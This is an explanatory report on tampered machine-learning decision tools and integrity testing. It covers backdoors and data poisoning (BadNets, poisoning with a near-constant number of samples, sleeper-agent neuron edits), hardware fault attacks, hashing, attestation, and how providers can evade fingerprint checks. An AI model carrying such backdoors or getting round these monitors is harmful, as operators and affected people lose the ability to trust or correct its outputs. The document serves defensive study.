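# Can a Compromised AI System Still Produce Valid Outputs? Anomaly Detection and Integrity Testing of Machine-Learning Decision Tools

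## How a decision tool can be tampered with and still give mostly correct answers

Banks, hospitals, government agencies and software companies use machine-learning models to make decisions or advise the people who make them. A decision tool is such a model together with the software, data and settings that turn its outputs into decisions or advice. An attacker who gains access to any of these parts can change what the tool does. The tool is compromised once someone has changed it without authority, even if it has not yet given a wrong answer. The change can be made anywhere from the training data to the memory of the machine that runs the tool.

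Many attackers have good reason to leave nearly all of a tool's answers unchanged. If a tool starts rejecting qualified applicants at random, people complain and an investigation follows, but a tool that gets only a few applications wrong each month, all chosen by the attacker, may go undetected for years. People who depend on such tools therefore need to know how far correct answers count as evidence that nobody has tampered with the system, and what a discovered intrusion implies about the answers they have already acted on.

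### What a trained model is

A model is a long calculation that turns numbers describing an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the fields of a loan application, into a score or a label. In a neural network, the most common design today, the calculation runs through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by a table of fixed numbers called weights (wᵢ), adds more fixed numbers called biases (bᵢ), and passes the results through a simple non-linear function (φ). The outputs of layer i, called its activations, are aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ). The activations change with each input because they depend on the input as well as the fixed weights and biases.

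Developers give the network examples with known answers, and a training program adjusts the weights until the network's answers come close to the known ones. The developers then measure the share of correct answers on a validation set, a batch of examples they held back from training. The finished model may have billions of weights, and an engineer cannot tell what it will do with a given input just by reading them. A reviewer can search ordinary software for the line of code that does the damage, but a tampered model may have no such line.

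### An intact system and a correct answer

An output is valid if it is correct by the standard that applied when the owner approved the tool, whether or not the system has been tampered with. Both intact and compromised systems can produce valid and invalid outputs.

A tool that nobody has tampered with can still make systematic errors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of a US intelligence research programme on hidden manipulation of models. It gives the example of a model that always associates cows with grass because its training photographs showed them together. Such a model may well miss a cow on a beach. Reese and colleagues call such flaws "natural trojans" and warn that an attacker could exploit them much like planted ones.

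A compromised tool can also keep giving right answers. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two releases of a Microsoft package for building AI agents (programs in which a language model takes actions such as running commands) carried code that stole credentials for cloud and software-development services whenever Python started. Any tool built on either release was compromised, but a thief who wants credentials doesn't need to change the tool's answers, and changing them might draw attention to the theft.

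The last of the four cases is a compromised tool that gives a wrong answer. Most people think of this case when they hear of tampering, but it can be the rarest. Tampering and errors can each occur without the other, so an auditor who finds one has not shown that the other is present.

### The stop sign with a yellow square

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs meeting a condition chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the classic demonstration, describes a hypothetical customer who pays an outside firm to train a network because training in-house is too expensive. The customer does not fully trust the firm, so keeps back a validation set and accepts the network only if it reaches a target accuracy on that set. A dishonest firm therefore needs a network that reaches the target on images the firm has never seen and gives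 the firm's chosen answer whenever the trigger is present.

Gu and colleagues built a response to a trigger into a network through its weights alone, by poisoning, which means tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The customer, who specified the layers, would notice the more obvious method of adding a second network to detect the trigger and override the answer. The researchers started with 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They copied some stop-sign images, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of the sign, labelled the copies as speed-limit signs, and trained the network on the whole collection. They did the same with a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower.

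Clean accuracy measures the share of inputs without the trigger that a model gets right. Attack success rate measures the share of inputs with the trigger on which the backdoor works. Here, that is the share of stickered stop signs that the network labelled as speed-limit signs.

| Network | Clean accuracy, average over classes | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs only | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
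| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The network compromised with the flower trigger did slightly better on ordinary signs than the untampered one. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. Their network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

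High clean accuracy therefore serves the attacker, who works to preserve it in a backdoored model. The customer's acceptance test measures only clean accuracy, since the validation images carry no stickers. If clean accuracy slips, the customer won't buy the model, and the backdoor will never be deployed. After the sale, good performance keeps the model in service.

The average accuracy hides a drop on speed-limit signs, which was twelve percentage points for the bomb trigger. A customer who compared the network class by class with an untampered one might have become suspicious, but customers who have to outsource training seldom have an untampered network to compare.

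Microsoft describes a backdoor in a language model as a learned instruction to do what the attacker chose if a particular phrase appears. The model runs no malicious code, so a scanner that looks for such code won't detect the backdoor.

### Where an attacker can get in

Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who controlled the entire training process. Most real attackers would have less control, and later research has largely shown how little they need.

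Training data is the part of a decision tool most exposed to tampering. Developers of large language models take much of their text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier work assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a stretch of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random word fragments. This was meant to create a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise. A hundred documents were not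 enough. With 250, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples and changed little when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The models kept their general abilities. They also behaved normally on phrases that resembled the trigger, so a tester who guessed a similar phrase but not the exact one would see nothing unusual.

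Gibberish is a crude result, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start would survive the later training that commercial models go through. A related backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) addressed much of this gap by poisoning 0.1% of the initial training text and then turning the models into command-line agents using only clean data. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command on roughly 92% of triggered inputs and behaved normally on the rest. Some attacks still succeeded when only 0.0005% of the text was poisoned.

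Many organisations download a finished model and adapt it instead of training their own. Gu and colleagues did this with their backdoored US network, retraining its last layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. Its accuracy on ordinary Swedish signs was 74.9%, compared with 72.7% for a network adapted in the same way from an untampered US model, so a user choosing between the two on their test scores would have picked the compromised one. When the trigger was present, the compromised network's accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other network, because the backdoor had survived in weakened form.

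Tampering is now a concern in industry. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft security account of attacks on coding agents, describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can let an attacker run code on a victim's machine.

An attacker can tamper with a model after training by editing its stored weights. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a method that changes fewer than ten neurons, the individual units of a network, without retraining. It reprograms neurons that rarely activate so that they recognise a trigger and make the model output the attacker's command. The trigger can be an ordinary event, and *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (Kobie, 2026) gives the example of the clock passing midnight into 2027. Until then the model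 passes its evaluations. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an attacker could get the necessary access through a compromised account, a development pipeline or a storage system, but that Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

While a model runs, its weights also sit in the machine's working memory. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) lists deliberately induced hardware faults among the known threats to models on small devices.

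An attacker can also compromise the tool without changing the model. Software prepares each input before the model processes it, for instance by resizing a photograph or converting a monthly salary into a yearly one. If an attacker alters that step for selected inputs, the model will still work correctly, but on the wrong facts. An attacker can also change the tool's settings. A lender's tool may approve loans by comparing a risk score with a threshold, so anyone who can edit the threshold can change decisions. In tools built on language models, the settings include written instructions, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes how a compromised library of instruction templates could pass hidden instructions to every agent that adopts the templates.

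Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that a harmless failure somewhere in the pipeline could also produce backdoor-like behaviour. Confirming that a tool has been altered therefore doesn't show whether anyone intended the change.

### A lender with five forced approvals a month

In a hypothetical example, a lender uses a tool to screen 10,000 loan applications a month. The intact tool gets 5% of them wrong, or about 500, including both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. An attacker has planted a backdoor that makes the tool approve any application containing a trigger, perhaps a particular phrase in the loan-purpose field, regardless of what else the application contains. Five applications a month contain the trigger. The tool decides the other 9,995 exactly as it would have without the backdoor.

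If all five applicants deserved refusal, the month's errors rise from about 500 to about 505, and accuracy slips from 95% to 94.95%. Chance alone moves the count by more than that. If errors are independent, the standard deviation of the monthly total is √(10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 22. More months of data help only slowly, because the excess grows in proportion to the number of months while the noise grows with the square root of that number. Even a lender who eventually learned the right answer for every application, and who knew that the untampered tool's error rate was exactly 5%, would need roughly fifteen years of records before the excess reached three standard deviations.

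Cruder tampering is easier to detect. An attacker who pushed the error rate from 5% to 8% would add 300 errors a month, an increase of about fourteen standard deviations. Gu and colleagues argue that anyone who ran a validation set would probably have noticed an earlier attack on collaborative training, in which poisoning 10% of the data caused a model to misclassify a target class 99% of the time.

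A small bias spread over many decisions is harder to classify. Suppose the attacker lowers the scores of applicants from one district slightly, turning 20 correct approvals a month into refusals. No single refusal looks odd, since each applicant was near the borderline. But the total eventually reveals the bias. On the same assumptions, the excess reaches three standard deviations in about eleven months, or sooner if the lender counts that district separately. In an essay on attacks against AI models, Banerjee expresses little concern about systematic ideological bias and more about backdoors, which can lie dormant. That ranking is less obvious for a lender, because twenty wrongful refusals a month hurt more people than five bad approvals, and a search for triggers would miss them.

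One purpose of a check is to confirm that the system is the approved one. The lender can do this by comparing the model with a reference copy, a stored version that the lender trusts. The comparison would expose an edit made to the weights after approval, but not the 500 ordinary errors. It would also miss a backdoor that came in with the training data, because the reference copy would contain the same backdoor.

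Another purpose of testing is to establish that the tool behaves well on average. The lender runs applications with known answers through the tool and counts the mistakes. The error rates of the intact and compromised tools differ by 0.05 percentage points.

The lender may instead want to know whether a particular output is right. A loan officer can check an approval by working through the application by hand, even with the backdoor still in place. To find all five forced approvals this way without knowing the trigger, the officer would have to check every approval the tool issued that month.

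## Checking that the model file and the running memory are unchanged

The lender in the loan example has a reference copy of the approved model and wants to know whether the model now making decisions is the same one. Comparing files of many gigabytes is awkward, so engineers compare short fingerprints of them. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. The comparison doesn't use clean accuracy, so keeping it high doesn't help an attacker pass this check.

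### Hashes, shared keys and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a fixed-length number called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest, short enough to print on one line. Changing any bit of the file produces an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest.

When the lender approves a model file A, it computes and stores d = H(A). Before loading a file A′ later, it computes d′ = H(A′). If d′ differs from d, A′ is not the approved file. If d′ equals d, the lender can treat the two files as byte-for-byte identical.

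Dhekne (2026) points out in *Modelstamp* that an attacker who can replace both the model file and the digest stored beside it can leave a matching pair. One remedy is to store a tag, t = HMAC_K(M), where M is the record containing the digest, K is a secret key and HMAC is a standard way of mixing a key into a hash. An attacker without K can't make a valid tag for an altered record. But checking a tag requires the same key as making one, so any server that can check tags can also forge them. Dhekne's tests confirmed that a key holder's forgery passes the check. A replay, in which an attacker puts back an older record with its genuine tag, also passes.

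Digital signatures don't need a shared secret. The publisher of a model holds a private key and gives out a matching public key. The publisher signs the file by computing its digest and combining it with the private key. The lender recomputes the digest from the file it received and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits. The public key cannot make signatures, so a break-in at the lender doesn't let anyone forge them, but someone who steals the private key can sign any file. The lender also has to make sure that the public key belongs to the publisher, usually through a certificate from an organisation that vouches for it.

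An attack can cause a mismatch, but so can an interrupted download, the wrong version of the model or an authorised update that nobody re-signed. The lender should refuse to load the file and then find out what caused the mismatch.

### Signing a model that keeps changing

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has a specification for signing models, and the chipmaker NVIDIA includes signed models and software packages in its guidance for secure deployment. Signing suits models less well than ordinary software. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) lists the parties who may handle one model: the suppliers of training data, the developer of the base model, a firm that fine-tunes it, another that compresses it to run faster, and the operator. Each change to the weights produces a new file, which needs a new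 digest and signature.

According to Spoczynski and Melara, most signing schemes assume a single trusted signer. A lender who buys a fine-tuned model may therefore have a valid signature from the last firm in the chain but no evidence about what the earlier firms did. Some tools also add a small set of weights or a template of written instructions to a base model as they run, and a signature on the base model doesn't cover those additions.

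Even a complete chain of signatures proves only that the file matches the reference. Dhekne notes that a model can pass every later check if it is already malicious when someone records it, for instance because of poisoned training data. Spoczynski and Melara note that developers still lack an efficient way to link a signed model cryptographically to its training data. Such a link would help investigators trace a poisoned document, but it wouldn't show that the documents were harmless.

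A signature match is still valuable because it lets the lender apply the results of its pre-approval tests on the reference copy to the file it is about to load. If those tests were poor, their results are just as unreliable for the loaded file.

### The same file in different surroundings

Separate software loads the model file and does the arithmetic. An update to that software can change the tool's behaviour without changing the file, so the file's digest stays the same.

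Dhekne's Modelstamp is a Python library that checks whether a model file has changed since it was saved. When a developer saves a model, the library writes a companion record with the file's SHA-256 digest, the Python version, the platform and the versions of selected software packages. Before anyone loads the model, the library recomputes the digest and compares it and the current versions with the record. The check must come first because some common Python formats for storing models can run code as soon as a program loads the file.

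Modelstamp compares only the installed packages it identifies as relevant to the model, because comparing all of them would produce constant warnings about irrelevant updates. In 14 controlled scenarios, it flagged the relevant changes and ignored the others. The median check took 0.032 seconds for a 10-mebibyte file and 3.334 seconds for a 1-gibibyte file, or roughly 310 mebibytes a second. A lender's scoring model may well be small enough that nobody would notice the delay. At the same speed, checking a 100-gigabyte language model would take about five minutes.

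Dhekne acknowledges that a changed version number doesn't show that the model behaves differently. Modelstamp can also miss tampering, because it records the version numbers of packages and not their contents. If an attacker edited an installed package without changing its version number, the record would still match.

The same model file can also behave differently on different hardware, because processors may round the results of the same calculation slightly differently. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) describes how the security firm CertiK used these differences to create a backdoor that makes an AI agent call tools only on particular hardware. A customer who tests such a model on one kind of machine and runs it on another may see the backdoor only on the second, even though the file is identical.

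### Between the check and the use

Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. The computer's main processor typically reads the file, hashes it and then copies the weights to the GPU. Spoczynski and Melara point out that an attacker with access to the GPU's memory, or to the connection leading to it, can alter the weights after the check. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. If the lender loads its model on the first of the month and leaves it running, the gap lasts until the next restart.

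In October 2026 the hardware-security company Eclypsium demonstrated what an intruder could do in that time. Lyngaas (2026) first reported the demonstration for CNN in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. Eclypsium's own account, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), describes the work as a partnership with NVIDIA, intended to show how compromised infrastructure could affect a model without ordinary security controls detecting it.

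The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) describes two demonstrations in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*. In one, researchers remotely changed a model's weights and raised the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking medical care at once. Eclypsium said such an attack takes less than a minute and users would not notice it. Two independent hardware-security experts endorsed the findings.

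The research report quoted in International Business Times' *AI Models Could Be Compromised Into Delivering Misinformation, Research Finds* (2026) refers to an "integrity gap" between the file that passed verification and the state that produces the answers. The gap covers more than the model's own weights, since add-on weights and written instructions sit in the same memory. The attacker needs a "sufficiently privileged component", meaning software or hardware that already has deep access to the machine. NVIDIA replied that the industry knew of such scenarios and that strong protections on memory access block this route. The demonstrations show how much damage an intruder with that access could do, but reveal little about how hard it is to gain. The damage is the main worry for a lender that relies on a signature check at start-up, because the file on disk would still match.

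### Hashing the weights where they run

Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs propose hashing the weights on the GPU using a Merkle tree. The GPU divides the weights into chunks and hashes each one, then repeatedly hashes the digests together in groups until a single root digest remains. Changing one weight changes the digest of its chunk and every digest above it, including the root. Comparing root digests therefore checks the whole model, and an engineer can follow the mismatched branches down to the altered chunk. After an authorised update, the GPU has to recompute only the branches that changed.

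A GPU can hash many chunks at once. Spoczynski and Melara report that this cuts the time to check a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds, which makes it practical to check a model repeatedly while it is in service. One of their sample commands runs a check every 30 seconds. Each check takes processing time and memory bandwidth away from answering requests, so Spoczynski and Melara advise operators to schedule the checks and the requests together.

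Developers can easily leave the gap open by accident. Spoczynski and Melara's sample code for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, reads the model file from disk once to hash it and again to load it. Anyone who swapped the file between the two reads would get an unverified model past the check. A safer loader would hash and load the same bytes, then hash the weights again once they were in the GPU's memory.

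An attacker can also evade repeated checks by altering the weights after one check and restoring the originals before the next. For an intruder who controls the machine, it is easier to alter the checking program so that it always reports a match.

### Attestation by hardware

Hardware attestation moves part of the checking out of such an intruder's reach. The software company Red Hat describes the usual sequence. A protected virtual machine hashes its critical software components as it starts. A management program requests evidence of the machine's state before sending it any sensitive work. An isolated hardware element then signs the list of hashes, and the management program compares the signed list with the approved one. In NVIDIA's guidance, the operator encrypts the model and releases the decryption key only after this comparison succeeds, so a machine that started with the wrong software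 cannot decrypt the model.

The signed list describes the machine as it started. It often covers the firmware and perhaps the core of the operating system, but not programs that start later, and it doesn't show whether memory was corrupted after start-up. The *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft for public review from the US research organisation MITRE, tries to fill this gap by treating the platform, the installed software and the running system as layers that each need their own evidence.

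Attestation also requires trust in the manufacturers. The security firm CENSUS evaluated Intel's and NVIDIA's attestation services and found that the main steps worked as expected, but that outsiders could not verify the firmware that everything else depends on. Spoczynski and Melara list hardware attestation of their GPU checks as a future capability that depends on new Intel features. Their current method therefore speeds up the hashing but does not yet prove that a trustworthy program did it.

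### Faults in memory

Bits in memory sometimes flip from 0 to 1 or back without any program writing to them. Radiation and electrical interference cause some of these faults. An attacker can cause others through a weakness called Rowhammer, in which one program's heavy use of memory disturbs another program's data.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed for the first time that Rowhammer works on a separate graphics card. They produced eight bit flips across four regions of memory on an NVIDIA A6000. In tests on five image-recognition models, a single flip could cut accuracy by 56% to 80%. One flip can do so much harm because, in the 16-bit format they studied, changing a bit that sets a number's scale can turn a weight of 0.5 into 32,768, which far outweighs the others in its layer.

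A lender would notice a collapse in accuracy on that scale within a day. Subtler effects are possible in principle. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which flipping 5 to 25 bits was enough to remove a language model's safeguards against harmful requests.

Lin and colleagues assumed that the card's error correction was off. Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each chunk of data, and on these NVIDIA cards it can repair one flipped bit per chunk and detect two. In July 2025, NVIDIA responded that turning error correction on stopped the attack. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that the same University of Toronto team has since overcome that defence. With error correction off, the new attack produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four models of card, compared with 16 per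 gigabyte for GPUHammer. Nearly all were isolated flips that error correction would have repaired, but a few chunks had two flipped bits, and two chunks had three. When a chunk has three flipped bits, the correction circuit changes it to the wrong value and reports no error.

The team then turned error correction on and attacked one region of an A6000's memory for a day. The attack caused eleven errors that the card detected but could not repair, and one silent corruption. Each detected error stopped all work on the card until someone reset it. For now this is a poor way to plant a backdoor, since one silent error a day is far short of two dozen well-chosen ones, and the eleven crashes would warn the operator. The researchers advise operators to monitor the card's error counters, avoid sharing cards between customers and restrict untrusted programs. They also used their attack to gain full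 administrative control of the host computer, which may be the greater danger, because an intruder with that much access has less need of bit flips to change a model.

### A fixed input as an alarm

Tahmasivand and colleagues built LM-Fix to detect flipped bits without hashing the weights. Before deployment, the operator runs a fixed test input of about 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) through the language model and stores the numbers its last layer produces. Later the operator runs the same input again, and if any of the numbers differ, something in the calculation has changed. An error in an early layer passes through all the later ones, so even a small fault usually affects the last layer's output.

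LM-Fix detected more than 94% of single-bit flips and nearly all cases with several flips. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it caught over 97% of 500,000 random single flips. It increased running time by about 1% to 7.7%, depending on the model. Because it tests the calculation as well as the stored weights, it can also detect faults in a processor's cache or arithmetic, which a hash of the weights would miss. It can then locate the damaged weights and repair them from a small store of redundant data, which is more than 100 times faster than reloading the whole model.

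The operator can run the test after the model has written each answer but before the user receives it. Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that longer intervals between tests are also safe because bit-flip attacks are slow. They cite about 30 hours for one effective flip in a region of GPU memory. The GPUThor results have weakened that argument for cards with error correction turned off.

Random flips are also easier to detect than deliberate edits. Tahmasivand and colleagues report that LM-Fix worked against recent bit-flip attacks on language models, but an attacker who knew the test input could search for changes that don't affect its result. The sleeper edit that Microsoft described, which reprograms a few rarely active neurons, might leave the result unchanged without any search if those neurons stay inactive on the test input. A hash of the weights would detect both kinds of edit because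 it covers every bit, whether or not the test input uses it.

### The checks at the lender

The lender's five forced approvals a month could come from tampering in several places. Suppose the lender checks the publisher's signature before loading the model, compares software versions with a Modelstamp record, and compares an hourly hash of the weights in memory with a digest taken from the signed file.

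| What the attacker changed | Signature on the model file | Record of software versions | Hourly hash of weights in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, before signing | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Stored model file, after signing | Catches | Misses | Catches |
| Code that converts monthly salaries to yearly ones | Misses | Catches only if a recorded version changes | Misses |
| Approval threshold | Misses | Misses | Misses |
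| Weights in memory, after loading | Misses | Misses | Catches if the change is still there |

The lender can close some of these gaps with little effort by hashing the conversion code and the threshold setting along with the model. Authorised staff may change the threshold often, and each change would then need a new approved digest and a record of who approved it. Extra hashing does not help with the poisoned training data.

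Hourly checks would also limit the damage from tampering in memory. At 10,000 applications a month, the tool makes about 14 decisions an hour, so if one check passes and the next fails, the lender has about 14 decisions to review. A lender that checked only at start-up and discovered the change at the end of the month would have to review all 10,000. The shorter list is complete only if nobody altered the weights and restored them between earlier checks. An attacker who knew when a triggered application would arrive could alter the weights for that application and restore them before the next check, and every hourly check would pass.

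## Checking a model run by someone else through its answers

The lender could hash its weights every hour because the model ran on its own machine. Suppose the lender now hands the approved model to a hosting company, sends applications over the internet and gets decisions back. The company controls the model file, the memory and any program that would hash them. Unless the company offers hardware attestation, the lender has only black-box access, meaning it can send inputs and see outputs but cannot read the weights.

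The lender can still record the approved model's answers to a set of inputs before handing it over, then send the same inputs later and compare. A different answer is evidence that something has changed. But most changes to a model don't affect most of its answers, so the lender may have to send many inputs before one gets a different answer.

### Inputs that react to small changes

Fingerprint queries are inputs whose answers are likely to change if the model changes. A classifier scores every possible label and picks the highest. On a clear photograph of a stop sign, one label scores far above the rest, so a small change to the weights won't change the answer. If several labels nearly tie, the same small change may be enough to change it. A method called IBSF adjusts the pixels of ordinary images to create such near-ties. Another, MiSentry, builds a set of altered models and searches for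 images that they label differently from the original.

Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, compared how well ordinary images and IBSF fingerprints reveal changes to a model. They trained three network designs on three image collections and altered each of the nine resulting models in 30 ways, including backdoors, flipped bits, retraining of the last layer and coarser rounding of the weights. On average, an alteration changed the label of 7.1% of ordinary images and 45.8% of IBSF fingerprints. At these rates, an owner who wants to see ten changed answers would need an average of about 141 ordinary images or 22 fingerprints.

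That saving depends on the provider treating the fingerprints like any other query. A dishonest provider can keep a copy of the original model, send suspected test queries to it and send all others to the altered model. The owner then gets exactly the answers on record.

### Why sensitive queries are recognisable

Hoque and colleagues proved that fingerprints can't be both much more sensitive than ordinary inputs and indistinguishable from them. They define the tampering sensitivity of an input x as the probability that a randomly drawn alteration changes its label:

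s(x) = Pr[label from altered model ≠ label from original model]

The gap Δ is the average of s(x) over fingerprints minus its average over ordinary inputs. The theorem puts a floor under the total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of query. This distance is 0 if both kinds follow the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap:

TV ≥ |Δ|

If a rule gives every input a number between 0 and 1, its average over fingerprints and its average over ordinary inputs can differ by at most TV. Sensitivity is such a rule because it is a probability, and its two averages differ by Δ, so Δ is at most TV.

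Balanced accuracy averages the share of fingerprints that a detector flags and the share of ordinary inputs that it lets through. Guessing gives 50%. The best possible detector achieves (1 + TV)/2, which is at least (1 + |Δ|)/2. For IBSF, the measured gap |Δ| was 0.387, so the best possible detector achieves at least (1 + 0.387)/2, or 69.3%.

A provider can detect some of the owner's secret fingerprints without knowing any of them in advance. It picks an altered model at random, runs each query through that model and the original, and flags the query as a likely fingerprint if the labels differ. This catches 45.8% of IBSF fingerprints and lets through 92.9% of ordinary images, an average of 69.3%.

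Such a detector would still miss more than half the fingerprints. Hoque and colleagues built much better detectors by training a classifier on features of the image and of the model's scores and activations, which the provider can collect in a single run. For each of the five fingerprinting methods they tested, the average ROC-AUC was at least 0.989 when the provider knew which method the owner used. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random fingerprint above a random ordinary input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

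| Queries | Labels changed by an alteration | Floor on balanced accuracy | Share the detector flagged | Queries needed after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBSF | 45.8% | 69.3% | 99.9% | 96,400 |
| SDBF | 49.4% | 71.1% | 100% | at least 708,000 |
| SSF | 13.0% | 52.9% | 99.8% | 151,400 |
| PublicCheck | 29.4% | 61.1% | 98.1% | 4,082 |
| MiSentry | 20.8% | 56.9% | 96.1% | 2,589 |
| Ordinary images | 7.1% | – | 1.2% | 221 |

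The last column gives the number of queries an owner needs for a 95% chance of seeing ten changed answers. Once the provider filters, ordinary images require less than a tenth as many queries as any fingerprinting method.

Sensitivity explains only part of this. SSF has the smallest gap and a floor barely above guessing, yet the detector found nearly all its fingerprints. Hoque and colleagues attribute much of the detector's success to traces that the generation process leaves in the images. A better generator might remove those traces, but the floor would remain.

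Fingerprints kept some advantage when the provider prepared for the wrong method, but an owner who relies on this is assuming that the provider won't guess the right one. Detectors trained on the other four methods caught 54.4% of PublicCheck fingerprints and 65.7% of MiSentry's. In the provider's worst case, a detector trained only on MiSentry caught about a quarter of PublicCheck's, and the owner needed 66 queries, compared with 221 when using ordinary images.

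The researchers also designed MAZE, a stealthier method that keeps fingerprints close to ordinary images in the model's internal activations. Detection of the fingerprints fell to 60.5%, but they also became less sensitive to changes in the model. An alteration changed 7.2% of their labels, hardly more than for ordinary images.

Real applications are therefore the lender's safest test queries, because a provider that sends them to the original model would have to send its customers' applications there too. Real applications are less effective at detecting subtle changes. Retraining the last layer changed only 0.24% of ordinary labels, so finding ten changed labels would take about 4,200 queries on average. Applications without the trigger would not reveal the backdoor behind the five forced approvals, however many the lender sent.

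### An authority that poses as a customer

Comparing answers requires an approved original, which a customer who pays a provider to train a model doesn't have. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a consumer protection authority pose as a customer, give the provider training data and instructions, and examine the model the provider trains. The method needs more than black-box access because it compares the models' raw scores, and its strongest version also uses the weights.

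Researchers have also looked for semantic backdoors, which respond to a natural kind of input instead of an added pattern such as a sticker. One of their poisoned models labelled pictures of fruit and vegetables as horses. Searches for a small trigger pattern are bad at detecting these backdoors because they have no such pattern.

Before approaching the provider, the authority trains 14 clean and 14 poisoned models. The clean ones differ in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples, as models trained without tampering normally do. To compare two models, the authority gives both the same images and measures how much their raw scores differ in direction for each image. The distance between the models is the standard deviation of these differences across the images. A model's suspicion score is its median distance from the clean models. The authority chooses the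 threshold score that best separates its clean models from its poisoned ones, then applies it to the provider's model.

Berta and colleagues tested this by holding out each of the 28 models in turn. The method classified 26 correctly on each of two image collections with ordinary training and standard test images. It classified all 28 correctly in several settings where training included slightly distorted images meant to make the model robust, so Berta and colleagues advise the authority to request such training. On a face-recognition task without this training, the method classified only 24 correctly with the best choice of images.

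They also tried a provider that knew the method. It first trained a clean model, then trained a poisoned one to imitate the clean model's scores on ordinary images. On a test of 50 models that included such imitations, the authority's accuracy was about 74% with standard test images and 86% with images generated from the suspect model itself. To generate these images, the authority looked for unusual inputs that the model confidently assigned to a class. For the horse model, some of them looked like fruit.

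Preparing the pool takes about 100 times the resources of training one model, though the authority can reuse it while the task stays secret. The authority can't build a pool for services that rely on the provider's private data. A provider that suspects an inspection can also train just the inspected model honestly, which applies the retained-original trick at the training stage.

### Why one language model gives different answers

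With a language model, even an honest provider's answers can differ from the recorded ones. These models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick less likely tokens. Turning the randomness off doesn't remove all the differences. Because of rounding, (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of additions depends on the hardware, the software and how many other requests the machine is handling. If two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model received the same prompt 1,000 times with the randomness off and produced 80 different answers.

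The program that runs a model can also change its answers. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on five of these programs and a reference implementation, keeping the weights, settings and hardware the same. In the most extreme case, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 78.5% on school mathematics problems with the reference program and 61.9% with another called Ollama. The two gave different answers to more than a quarter of the questions. Some of the differences came from rounding and others from default settings. A routine software change can alter far more answers than a carefully designed backdoor, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence of tampering.

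### Testing whether an API serves the claimed model

Auditors can check whether a provider's answers, taken together, resemble those of the model it claims to run. Most research on this concerns providers that save money by secretly serving a cheaper model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes one unofficial service that advertised GPT-5 at the official price but whose responses matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

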